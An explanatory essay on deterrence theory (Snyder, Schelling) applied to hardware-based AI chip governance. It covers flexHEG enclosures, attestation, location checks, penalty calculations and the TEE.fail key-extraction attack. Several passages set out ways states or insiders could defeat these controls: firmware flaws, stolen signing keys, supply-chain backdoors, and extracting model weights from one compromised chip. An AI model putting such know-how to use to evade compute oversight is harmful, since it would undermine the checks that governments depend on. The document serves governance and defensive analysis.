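# Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment in hardware-based AI governance

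## What do denial and punishment mean for a governed AI chip?

Hardware-based AI governance uses features in computer chips to check or limit what people do with artificial intelligence. The chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in the data centres where companies train and run large AI models. Training a leading model can take thousands of them, and only a handful of firms can manufacture them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why governments find chips easier to regulate than data or algorithms: outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that a large training run needs, sellers can withhold chips, and officials can count the calculations that chips perform.

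A governed AI chip is a data-centre AI chip with built-in mechanisms to verify or restrict where or how its owner uses it. A state that wants more computing power than the rules allow has a reason to defeat these mechanisms, and it has laboratories, engineers and, usually, the chips themselves in its own buildings. Other states can use deterrence by denial, which means ensuring that tampering will probably fail, take too long or cost too much. They can also use deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to retaliate whether or not the tampering works.

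### Snyder and Schelling

Both terms come from the nuclear strategy of the 1950s. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder introduced them in a short paper of January 1959, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, and built them into a wider theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961). *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (Rushby, 2025) quotes an article Snyder published between these two works, which describes denial as being able to keep the other side from gaining anything by its move. Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces what the enemy is physically able to do.

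The standard case was NATO's position in Cold War Europe, where Soviet ground forces were much stronger than NATO's. NATO could try to deter an invasion by fielding enough troops to stop one, so that Soviet leaders would expect to gain no territory. Alternatively, the United States could threaten nuclear retaliation, which would have done terrible damage without necessarily holding any territory. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Europeans began to doubt the nuclear threat once Soviet weapons could reach American cities. An American president who carried it out would invite a nuclear attack on the United States in return.

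Snyder's 1959 paper described this trade-off in general terms. The deterring side is fairly unlikely to carry out a punishment, but the damage would be great and hard for the aggressor to calculate in advance. With denial, the response is likely, but the damage is smaller and easier to estimate. Snyder warned that nobody could draw an "absolutely sharp distinction" between the two. A small American force on the border in Europe, for example, might do little to stop an invasion, but it could add a good deal to the threat of punishment because an attack on it would make American retaliation more believable.

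The economist Thomas Schelling drew a different distinction, between keeping someone from starting an act and making someone do or stop one. In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), he called the second "compellence". If I park my car across your road, I deter you from driving through, because the decision to collide is yours and I can wait forever. If you want me to move, you have to drive at me and convince me that you can no longer stop. Compellence therefore usually requires the threatening side to act first. It also needs a deadline, or the other side can keep putting off compliance, and a statement of how much compliance is enough, because "go back" is less clear than "stay where you are".

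Schelling argued that deterrent and compellent threats also depend on an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that stopping will prevent the shot. With a deterrent threat, each day that the listener stays put and isn't shot supports the assurance, but a compellent threat has no such record. Getting an opponent to stop something already under way counts as compellence, even if the threatening side had hoped to deter it.

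The distinction matters for chips because the same penalty can be used to deter a state from breaking open its chips or to make it stop using chips it has already opened. Suppose a supplier announces that it will stop selling chips to any state that breaks open the ones it has. While the chips are intact, this is deterrence, and the supplier only has to wait. Once the state is running opened chips, the supplier has to impose the cutoff, set a date and decide what would count as stopping. It could demand that the state hand the chips back, admit inspectors or delete the models it has trained in the meantime. It would also have to persuade the state that sales would resume afterwards.

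### What a governed chip contains

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A flexHEG has a guarantee processor, a secure enclosure and a response to tampering.

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor that all data and instructions pass through on their way into or out of the AI chip. It can count operations, encrypt data and sign statements with a private key, a secret number that lets others confirm which device produced a statement. A developer could use it to show a foreign government that training a model took less than some amount of computation, without revealing the model or the exact amount. The processor's firmware, its low-level software, can also enforce rules, such as blocking any training run above a given size. The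 processor can be configured to let different parties set those rules, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. To keep rules and security fixes current, the processor could block the chip unless the owner installs updates at regular intervals. Petrie and colleagues suggest every three months as an example.

The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor, and contains a system that detects intrusion. If someone tries to get in, the tamper response wipes the secrets inside, including the private key, so the chip can no longer sign anything a verifier would accept. Optionally, the response can also blow microscopic fuses on the AI chip, which permanently disables it. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. It therefore affects only a chip that someone is tampering with,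 and a foreign government can't use it to disable other chips.

Nobody manufactures flexHEG chips yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years. In April 2026, Ansari placed the design among those that still need research and development. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, describes enforcement mechanisms generally as policy proposals that engineers could not yet build from.

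Some of the necessary features are already in chips on sale, though. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused into it at manufacture, checks that its firmware carries a valid signature when it starts, and can report its own state to a remote verifier. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), finds comparable features in AMD, Apple and Intel products. But manufacturers designed these features for commercial customers, and typically not to withstand a well-funded attacker with the chip in a laboratory. Closing that gap requires hardening, which means technical measures that make the governing mechanism harder, slower or more expensive to defeat. CNAS estimated that leading firms could do this work in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the resulting chips are in use.

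Hardening can make a device tamper-evident or tamper-resistant. A tamper-evident device keeps lasting evidence of interference, like a seal that nobody can reattach. It doesn't have to prevent interference, but it is of little use unless an inspector eventually checks it. A tamper-resistant device is difficult to interfere with, or disables itself when someone tries. CNAS considers tamper evidence the more feasible next step, and possibly sufficient where occasional inspections can take place. Ansari goes further and argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governance hardware in general, on the model of nuclear inspections, because it is unrealistic to require absolute protection against a state.

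Location verification checks roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The result is typically good enough to identify a country. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. But if someone extracts a chip's signing key, a correct answer no longer shows where that chip is, so physical protection matters even though the check happens over the internet.

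An operating licence is a signed permission that the manufacturer or a regulator must renew periodically for a chip to keep working. If the licence lapses, the chip stops or slows down. One scheme that Ansari describes would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance. Licences can serve denial or punishment, depending on which chips lose them. Withholding a licence from a smuggled chip is denial, because the smuggler gains nothing. It is punishment if the issuer withholds licences from a state's untouched chips because the state opened others elsewhere.

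### Who deters whom

Under export controls, the exporting state tries to deter buyers, smugglers and possibly a government behind them from misusing exported or smuggled chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls alone don't let American officials see where a chip goes after the sale or who uses it, and CNAS proposes on-chip mechanisms partly to provide that information. The chips are on the target's territory, where the exporter's inspectors may never get access.

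In domestic regulation, a government oversees companies that are subject to its own laws. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for computing power, with no independent technical check. Chips could provide that check. Deterrence is also easier than in the other settings, because a government can send inspectors into a data centre at home and take its operator to court, and a broken seal may be all the evidence it needs.

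In an agreement between rivals, the states deter each other. Both hold governed chips, and each worries that the other has hidden a flaw in the design, so Petrie and colleagues want everything open to audit. They distinguish a verification-based agreement, in which chips only supply proof of compliance and states respond if the proof fails or stops, from a ruleset-based agreement, in which the chips themselves block forbidden computations. Because no court has authority over the parties, any punishment for a violation has to come from the states that the violation has just put at a disadvantage.

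Hostility also varies within each of these settings, so CNAS classifies deployments as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial.

### Two meanings of "denial"

Chip policy also uses "denial" in a sense that has little to do with Snyder's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Washington has so far used its control over computing power to limit or "deny outright" advanced AI capabilities to its adversaries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has the same aim and proposes treating AI chips like enriched uranium, by tracking them and keeping them from rogue actors. This is better called capability denial, which means keeping chips, or the tools for making them, out of an actor's hands.

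Capability denial works whatever the actor decides, because a state without chips cannot train a large model. Deterrence by denial depends on a decision by a state that has the chips, considers opening them and concludes that the attempt is not worth making. In Snyder's vocabulary, capability denial is closer to defence than to deterrence. Military theory has a similar confusion over terms. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, complain that "deterrence by denial" has become an umbrella term for actions with little in common, and they separate out "capability elimination", which leaves an adversary without the means to act. One of their examples is the Allied sabotage of heavy water plants in the Second World War, which was meant to keep Germany from getting a nuclear weapon, not to persuade it to stop trying.

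The two policies can conflict. CNAS presents governed chips partly as an alternative to sweeping export bans, since a seller who can restrict a chip's use after delivery may be willing to sell more of them. This approach gives up some capability denial and relies on deterrence instead. Limiting sales more tightly also has a drawback, because when a state can buy few chips legally, each one it manages to unlock is worth more to it.

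### The decision rule

The pieces fit into a simple inequality. A state tampers if

p·V − K > q·r·S

The left side is what the state expects to gain from tampering, after paying for the attempt. The right side is the punishment it expects.

| Symbol | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the tampering succeeds | Hardening lowers it |
| V | Value to the state of the computing power it gains | Delay lowers it |
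| K | Cost of breaking the chips | Hardening raises it |
| q | Chance that others detect the tampering and attribute it to the state | Tamper evidence, inspections and location checks raise it |
| r | Chance that they then carry out their threat | Depends on their interests and resolve |
| S | Harm that the punishment does to the state | Depends on the penalty |

Strategists have long used formulas of this type. The encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* gives a general version, in which the likelihood and harm of a carried-out threat must outweigh the likelihood and benefit of a successful attack. A version by the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita reproduces, assumes that the aggressor benefits only if no retaliation comes. That assumption fits chips badly, since a state may suffer the penalty and still keep the model it trained. The rule above therefore allows for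 punishment of both successful and failed attempts. It also splits the chance of retaliation into q and r, because a state could open chips secretly in a closed building, whereas a Soviet invasion of West Germany would have been obvious.

The left side represents denial. If K is larger than p·V, tampering has a negative expected payoff even without a threat of punishment, so denial deters by itself. Hardening can achieve this by lowering p or raising K, but the effects differ. Lowering p takes away a share of V, so it removes more from the expected gain of a state that values computing power highly. Raising K takes away the same amount whatever V is, and a rich state in a hurry may simply pay. K includes laboratory bills and the loss of any chip that destroys itself during a failed attempt. That loss may feel like a penalty, but it belongs with denial because it is part of the cost of trying.

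Delay matters because computing power loses value with time. If opening the chips takes years, the state gets old hardware when its rivals already have newer chips and better models. V also measures only what tampering adds to what the state could have had anyway. A state with good chips of its own gains less from breaking foreign ones, so V falls, but this does little to make its rivals safer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that on-chip controls would give adversaries another reason to develop their own chips.

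The terms on the right side multiply, so one weak term lowers the whole product. Even a devastating penalty won't deter an attacker who is sure of escaping detection or sure that the threat is a bluff. Some measures work on both sides at once. When a flexHEG chip wipes its key, the attacker can no longer produce valid proofs, which is denial, and the verifier notices that the proofs have stopped, which raises q. Ordinary faults will sometimes stop the proofs too, so a missing proof is grounds for inspection but not yet for attribution. Early discovery can also reduce V if other states respond before the tamperer gets much use out of its chips.

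All six quantities are the state's own estimates, and they may be wrong. Rushby's survey of the literature repeatedly emphasises that deterrence depends on what an adversary perceives, and that adversaries do not always weigh gains and losses as a theorist would. Zilincik and Sweijs see an advantage in denial because a state can demonstrate its defences in advance more easily than its willingness to punish. Chip makers could do something similar by inviting outsiders to break their products, and CNAS recommends a public prize for finding flaws. But this would be less convincing than a display of military defences, because a state that has privately found a flaw knows that p is high and has every reason to keep quiet, so an unclaimed prize would not change its estimate.

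Schelling's distinction also changes the state's calculation. Once a state has opened its chips, it has already spent K and knows that the attempt succeeded. Whether it stops now depends on the value it still expects from the chips and the penalties it can avoid by giving them up. Hardening no longer affects its decision, and a threat large enough to deter the state beforehand may be too small to make it stop.

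## What can hardening alone deny, and to whom?

Hardening can lower an attacker's chance of breaking a governed chip and raise the cost of trying. How much of either it takes to deter an attacker depends on their budget and whether they mind getting caught.

### Contexts and adversaries

CNAS distinguishes three adversarial contexts, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reproduces the definitions. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial amounts but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very large amounts and don't care whether they are discovered.

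In the minimal case, hardening has to block the cheap attacks, which mostly target software. The chip should reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, and any operating licence that is forged, reused or copied from another chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes a fix for each of these, such as writing the chip's own identity number into its licence. An attacker would then have to open the hardware, which someone with a small budget and a strong fear of discovery probably won't do.

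A covert adversary has the resources to open the hardware, so hardening has to ensure that tampering leaves evidence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) counts as covert adversaries both companies under domestic regulation and states whose compliance with a treaty others are verifying. A company can involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone else might report it, although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. A state could use hundreds of specialists, and if it helped design the chips, it could have added a weakness that only its own engineers know about. But if inspectors check chips at random, an attacker has to limit physical tampering to changes the inspectors won't notice, or to the few chips it could plausibly report as lost.

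Tamper evidence deters only because a court or another state might respond after finding the broken seal. So in a covert context, hardening mostly raises the chance of detection, and its effect depends on a threat of punishment.

Petrie and Aarne describe a state that has openly abandoned its treaty commitments and puts thousands of experts to work looking for flaws. Such a state doesn't care if a broken seal reveals its tampering, so Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can get around the rules. CNAS's long-term goal is "tamper-proofing", which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* defines as making tampering impossible within the budget of any relevant attacker. This standard is very demanding if the attacker is a major power.

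Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers by their resources. Commercial actors mostly attack software, and existing techniques can in principle stop these attacks. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can also attack some chips physically with equipment anyone can buy, but not on an industrial scale. States have semiconductor laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter it. Ansari argues that tamper resistance should make circumvention more expensive than compliance for the first two tiers, but that for states it is enough if an attack leaves detectable evidence.

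This is more realistic than tamper-proofing, but it only covers states that want to hide their actions. Ansari's tiers classify attackers by what they can do and CNAS's contexts by what they are willing to be seen doing, so the same state could be a covert adversary one year and an open one the next. Against an open adversary, Ansari's argument has to rest on a separate claim, that altering thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for a very capable state. Hardening can therefore deny an open adversary a large amount of computing power only if the adversary has to break the chips one at a time.

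### Breaking chips one at a time or all at once

The cost of tampering, K in the decision rule, has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of chips:

K = F + c·n

F is the cost of finding a method that works, n is the number of chips the state wants to open, and c is the cost of opening each one, including labour, machine time and ruined chips. For physical tampering, c is high. For a firmware flaw that works on every chip of the same model, c is close to zero.

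In this invented example, finding a way to physically tamper with a chip and finding a firmware flaw each cost $100 million. Tampering then costs another $20,000 per chip, while exploiting the flaw costs nothing more.

| Chips opened | Average cost per chip, physical tampering | Average cost per chip, firmware flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| 100,000 | $21,000 | $1,000 |

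Physical tampering costs the state at least c per chip, however many chips it opens. If c is more than an unlocked chip is worth to the state, the attack isn't worth making at any scale. Exploiting a firmware flaw has no such minimum cost per chip, so it looks like a better investment the more chips a state owns.

Opening chips also takes time. If each team can open one chip a day, 100 teams need 1,000 days to open 100,000. Petrie and Aarne expect the feasibility of a large physical operation to depend on the success rate, the available equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. If half of all attempts destroy the chip, the state uses up two chips for every one it unlocks, which matters a lot when chips are scarce.

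A stolen secret, like a firmware flaw, can compromise many devices at once. Someone with the key that signs operating licences could issue a licence to any chip that accepts that key. Petrie and Aarne also worry about insiders. They note that for one type of enclosure, a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak the firmware an attacker needs to get all their opened devices working again.

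Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states. A backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging can spread through a whole production run, so the attacker doesn't need to open chips individually. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose placing inspectors at the factory and testing a random sample of finished devices. If testers examine one device in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. The same formula gives about a 10% chance for a batch of 100 and near certainty for 10,000. Sampling therefore works best against the large batches that a state would need for training, but only if testers can recognise the backdoor. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available countermeasures in *Verifiable Semiconductor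 Manufacturing* and found that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

Designers can try to turn cheap, scalable breaks into expensive ones. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each checking separately for a valid authorisation, so that there is no single point to attack. Ansari doubts that the published budget of about 40,000 transistors per block leaves enough room for defences against physical attacks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests varying the design between chips, so that a method that breaks one design works on only a fraction of chips. Mandatory security updates also help, but a state that has already used a flaw to escape the update requirement can decline the patch.

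### When one device is enough

According to Aarne and Petrie, the number of governed chips an attacker must break into depends on the goal. Training a powerful model in violation of the rules would take a large number of compromised chips. A few would be enough to fine-tune a model (adjust it with further training) or run it in a forbidden way, though only on a small scale. Extracting a powerful model from the governed system may take just one.

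A model is a file of numbers, called weights. Governed chips can keep the weights encrypted whenever they leave the enclosure, but a chip needs them in readable form to run the model. Large models are usually spread over many chips, but this gives limited protection, because in the communication scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, a compromised device holds keys that can decrypt the data other devices send it. An attacker who extracts the weights can copy them to any number of ordinary chips.

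In the formula, n is 1 and the per-chip cost hardly matters. An attacker who would never spend $20,000 on each of 100,000 chips might spend many times that on a single chip, and can afford to ruin hundreds of others while practising. The attacker could be a state that trained the model and now wants to run it without the agreed restrictions, or an outsider who has bribed someone in the data centre. Hardening can still help by wiping the keys when someone breaks in, but the wipe has to work nearly every time.

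Someone who steals a model still needs computing power to use it widely, and an actor with few chips of any kind can run only a few copies. This limits the damage from a model that is dangerous mainly when many copies are running, but does little about a model that could, for example, give a small group the instructions for a weapon.

### What delay is worth

Even if hardening can't stop a state from opening its chips, it can slow the work. Petrie and Aarne cite Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a stock of chips that is 10% of the world total today will be about 4% in a year, 2% in two years and less than 1% in three. They also cite an estimate that chips stop being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the launch of the generation that replaces them.

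Suppose a state takes two years after a new generation comes out to find a way into its older chips. That leaves it between about eight months and just under two years of frontier use, before counting the time it takes to open the chips one by one. In the example above, 100 teams needed 1,000 days to open 100,000 chips. At that pace they would open only about 26% to 69% of the stock before all of it was out of date, and the last chips opened would get hardly any use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* adds that if manufacturers fix known flaws in each new generation, attackers have to start again every two or three years.

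Delay hurts a state most if it is racing to have the best models, since falling two years behind may defeat the purpose. But someone who wants a model with one specific dangerous ability can wait. Ansari points out that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so an old chip becomes more useful for this purpose each year, even as its share of the world's computing power shrinks. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances help those with more computing power, who can use their stronger models to develop countermeasures. That may be right for some threats, but it assumes that defenders can turn a lead in AI into working protection quickly enough.

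A state can also hide much of the delay. It could secretly spend two years perfecting a method on a handful of chips while keeping the rest of its stock in compliance, then open the rest as fast as its teams can work. To outside observers, the delay would appear to start only when the state openly broke the agreement. The work required to open each chip therefore gives better protection than the difficulty of finding a method, because a state can't open 100,000 chips in advance without a much greater risk of being noticed.

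### How commercial hardware has fared

Confidential computing is the closest thing to a governed chip that companies can buy today. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas inside a processor that keep a customer's data secret from whoever operates the machine. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed report of what software is running. Many proposals for verifying AI computations would build on these attestations.

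In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the TEEs in current server processors from Intel and AMD. The attacker needs physical access to the server. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers' device costs under $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts. They used it to extract the secret keys that sign attestations. Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs relies on these processors as its trust anchor, so an attacker with the keys could run AI workloads without any TEE protection while the attestation still appeared valid.

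Neither processor company treated this as a flaw it had to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of the product's protections. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position on physical attacks unchanged. That position dates from two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked on servers with an older type of memory. Nvidia didn't claim that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering either, according to Petrie and Aarne (April 2025).

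The companies' position makes sense for cloud computing, where the operator guards the building and has a reputation to lose. In AI governance, though, the operator is the suspected attacker. A company or state that wanted to fake its compliance reports would have unlimited physical access to its own servers.

*TEE.fail* also weakens Ansari's expectation that commercial actors will stick to software and that physical attacks will come mainly from the second tier and above. Almost any company could afford the equipment, which costs under $1,000. Developing the attack also took skilled researchers, but its publication spares later attackers much of that work. An attacker might need only one extracted key to sign many false reports, at least until verifiers stopped trusting that key.

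The attack is weaker evidence about mechanisms other than attestation. The researchers took keys from the server's main processor, not from the GPU, and they didn't try to defeat an operating licence inside an AI chip. Their result shows that today's attestations can't be trusted when the machine's owner is the attacker, but not how much it would cost to unlock a GPU built to block unauthorised work.

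Newer GPUs have closed some gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 doesn't encrypt its main memory or its direct links to other GPUs, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described systems with several GPUs and encrypted links between them. This matters because frontier training uses thousands of GPUs together, and earlier versions of confidential computing could protect only one at a time. But encrypting the links doesn't fix a weakness in verification. In the system that paper describes, a verifier still relies on a signed report from the Intel processor as well as one from the GPU, and *TEE.fail* extracted signing keys, including Intel's.

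### How soon could stronger enclosures be ready?

Much stronger enclosures already exist for other devices. Banks and governments use small security processors that store keys and wipe them if someone breaks in. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such equipment, all from IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though someone did break an older IBM model. The manufacturers publish little about how the defences work. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. That cost is c in the formula above, so the case for denying computing power to an open adversary depends on a number that outsiders don't know.

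AI chips are also harder to enclose. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. Chips also fail often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians can't easily repair a machine that destroys itself when someone opens it. False alarms would be expensive too, and even a low rate would add up in a cluster of thousands of machines.

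Designers can put a whole server tray or rack in one enclosure, which is easier because it requires less adaptation to each type of chip. But a larger enclosure has more surface to defend, and an attacker who gets through it once reaches every chip inside. This lowers the attacker's cost per chip, which hardening against an open adversary should raise.

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres could be ready in one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work, because it could borrow seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring. Building the full mechanism into new chips would take longer. They estimate one to four years to add it to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start serious work. If manufacturers had started when the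 report came out, the new chips would displace the old ones between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building this decade.

They give no comparable date for an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state, and suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge whether one is feasible. Some tools for examining and altering chips are getting cheaper, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, although chips are also becoming more complex and harder to navigate.

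These timelines explain why some researchers propose securing the building instead. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system for existing hardware that depends on guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring. The system can include seals and signing keys, but never as the only defence. This could be quicker to set up, but it needs a host state that admits the guards and lets them stay.

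### What no hardening can deny

Hardening protects only the chips that have it. Manufacturers have already sold huge numbers of AI chips without governance mechanisms, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that this stock will keep growing until the mechanisms are ready. Aarne and Petrie suggest using manufacturers' records to take a census of existing chips, and refitting some of them. Ageing would also help once governed chips have become the standard, because old ungoverned chips lose their share of the total as quickly as governed ones.

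A state with its own chip industry can also leave the mechanism out. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical feature could prevent this, so the rules on which chips need mechanisms would depend on continuing negotiation. If a smuggled chip has a mechanism, its new owner still has to defeat it, but smuggled chips without one can be used freely. Exemptions create a similar gap. Aarne and Petrie think rules could probably exempt consumer graphics cards, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* cites reports from 2023 of assembly lines converting such cards for AI data centres.

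Hardening doesn't stop a government from openly seizing chips. If it takes over a foreign company's data centre, the chips will keep doing everything their rules allow until any operating licence they need runs out. The rules of chips that only provide verification allow everything, so the government can stop sending proofs and train whatever it likes without breaking into them. Only chips that block forbidden work can deny computing power to an open adversary, so a verification-based agreement can't do so, however good its hardware is.

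### Could hardening make a registry unnecessary?

Aarne and Petrie ask a practical version of the same question. They want an international registry that records who owns each governed chip and, ideally, where it is. Such a registry would be intrusive and would take work to maintain, so they consider what would have to be true for a flexHEG system to do without one. They give three conditions:

1. Everyone can trust all flexHEG devices to be perfectly tamper-proof, including that they disable themselves beyond repair when they detect tampering.
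2. Everyone can trust the mechanism always to block violations, so that there is no need for deterrence by punishment.
3. Nobody is worried that someone will use chips without flexHEG mechanisms to break the rules.

If all three held, hardening alone would be enough. Aarne and Petrie think this might happen eventually, but consider it very unlikely when states first rely on the system for something serious.

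They doubt the first condition because early enclosures won't be perfect against someone with unrestricted access to the device. Inspectors would have to check a random selection of chips for signs of tampering, which requires knowing who has which chips. But deterrence may not require perfection. Petrie and Aarne's standard in the technical report is that circumvention should cost more than it is worth for most actors in most circumstances. A good but imperfect enclosure might meet that standard for an attacker who needs 100,000 chips, but it might not for someone who needs to open only one to extract a valuable model. In that second case, the first condition is close to a real requirement.

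The second condition fails if chips only verify, since their owner can stop providing proofs at any time. It is also hard to meet with chips that enforce rules, because someone has to write those rules in advance. Petrie and Aarne list mistakes in the rules among the weaknesses attackers could exploit, for example by making a forbidden training run look like permitted work. An enclosure cannot stop a violation that the rules fail to recognise. Other states would then have to respond after the fact, and they would need to know whose chips were used.

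The third condition is the furthest from being met because many ungoverned chips are already in use. Aarne and Petrie would register these too, so inspectors could check that nobody was assembling them into large clusters. Better hardening of new chips would not make the old ones any less of a problem, and could even make them more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid the rules.

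## How large and how certain must the penalties be?

If hardening leaves tampering worth trying, the expected punishment has to outweigh what the state still expects to gain. Rearranging the decision rule shows how large a penalty this takes:

S > (p·V − K) / (q·r)

The first bracket is the state's expected gain, and the second is its chance of suffering the penalty.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A state values the computing power it could unlock at $10 billion (V). Breaking the chips would cost $1 billion (K) and has an 80% chance of working (p). The state thinks there is a 50% chance that others will catch it (q) and a 30% chance that they will then retaliate (r).

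The state's expected gain is 0.8 × $10 billion − $1 billion = $7 billion. It puts the chance of suffering the penalty at 15% (0.5 × 0.3), so the penalty has to exceed $7 billion ÷ 0.15, or about $47 billion. If the state values the computing power at $100 billion instead, the penalty has to exceed about $527 billion, which is more than the annual economic output of most countries.

| Change to the example | Penalty must exceed, if V = $10 billion | Penalty must exceed, if V = $100 billion |
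|---|---|---|
| None | $47 billion | $527 billion |
| K doubles to $2 billion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| p halves to 0.4 | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| r doubles to 0.6 | $23 billion | $263 billion |
| q and r both rise to 1 | $7 billion | $79 billion |

Doubling the cost of breaking the chips, K, reduces the necessary penalty by about $7 billion in both columns, which is 14% of the smaller figure but only about 1% of the larger one. Bringing the second threshold down to $47 billion would require either raising K to $73 billion through hardening or lowering the chance of success from 80% to 8%.

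Doubling either r or q halves the penalty needed to deter a state, however much it values the chips. This matters because penalties have an upper limit. For example, a supplier can withhold only the chips it would otherwise have sold. If the worst penalty anyone can impose would cost either state $30 billion, the first state is deterred once the chance of that penalty rises from 15% to just over 23%. The second state expects to gain $79 billion, so it would tamper even if the $30 billion penalty were certain. Only better hardening or a harsher penalty could deter it.

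### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a 15% chance of losing $47 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $7 billion. A cautious government would probably fear the gamble more. A government that believes it is about to lose an AI race might prefer the gamble, since complying also leads to an outcome it considers very bad. So the same penalty could deter one state but not another, even if their estimates are identical.

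The rule also describes a single decision, but a state that opens its chips has to hide the tampering for as long as it uses them. If others have a 20% chance of discovering it each year, they have a 49% chance of doing so within three years. A state will also revise its estimate of r after seeing others punish or ignore a violation.

The state gets the computing power soon, but sanctions may take years to do their full damage, possibly under a different government. Leaders who care mostly about the next few years will count V almost in full and discount S.

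Finally, the state may misjudge any of the numbers. If the real chance of detection is 50% but the state believes it is 25%, the necessary penalty doubles to about $93 billion. Secret detection methods catch more violators, but they don't deter a state that doesn't know about them.

### Dividing resources between denial and punishment

The worked example takes the strength of denial and punishment as given. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) examines how a defender should divide a fixed military budget between them. In this model, denial means forces that can defeat an attack, and punishment means weapons that damage the attacker's civilian population and economy. The aggressor sees how the defender has split the budget, then decides whether to fight. The defender cares only about avoiding war, but doesn't know exactly how much the aggressor values peace.

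The result depends on how the effect of each kind of spending changes as spending grows. Each unit of punishment harms the aggressor by the same amount. The first units of denial do little, because a small army hardly improves the defender's chance of beating a much larger one. Extra forces make the most difference when the two sides are fairly close, and progressively less once the defender is likely to win.

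In Nakao's numerical illustration, the aggressor has 2 units of fighting strength. A defender with less than about 1.5 units to spend should put everything into punishment. A defender with between 1.5 and 2.9 units should put everything into denial. A defender with more than 2.9 should put 2.9 into denial and the rest into punishment. Nakao suggests North Korea as an example of the first group; Germany, Italy and Japan as examples of the second; and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as examples of the third.

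For chips, a weak defender is a government that can afford only hardening that a state laboratory would get through. The model implies that spending a little more on hardening adds almost no deterrence, and that the money should go towards deterrence by punishment instead. This fits Ansari's argument that tamper evidence is the right standard against states.

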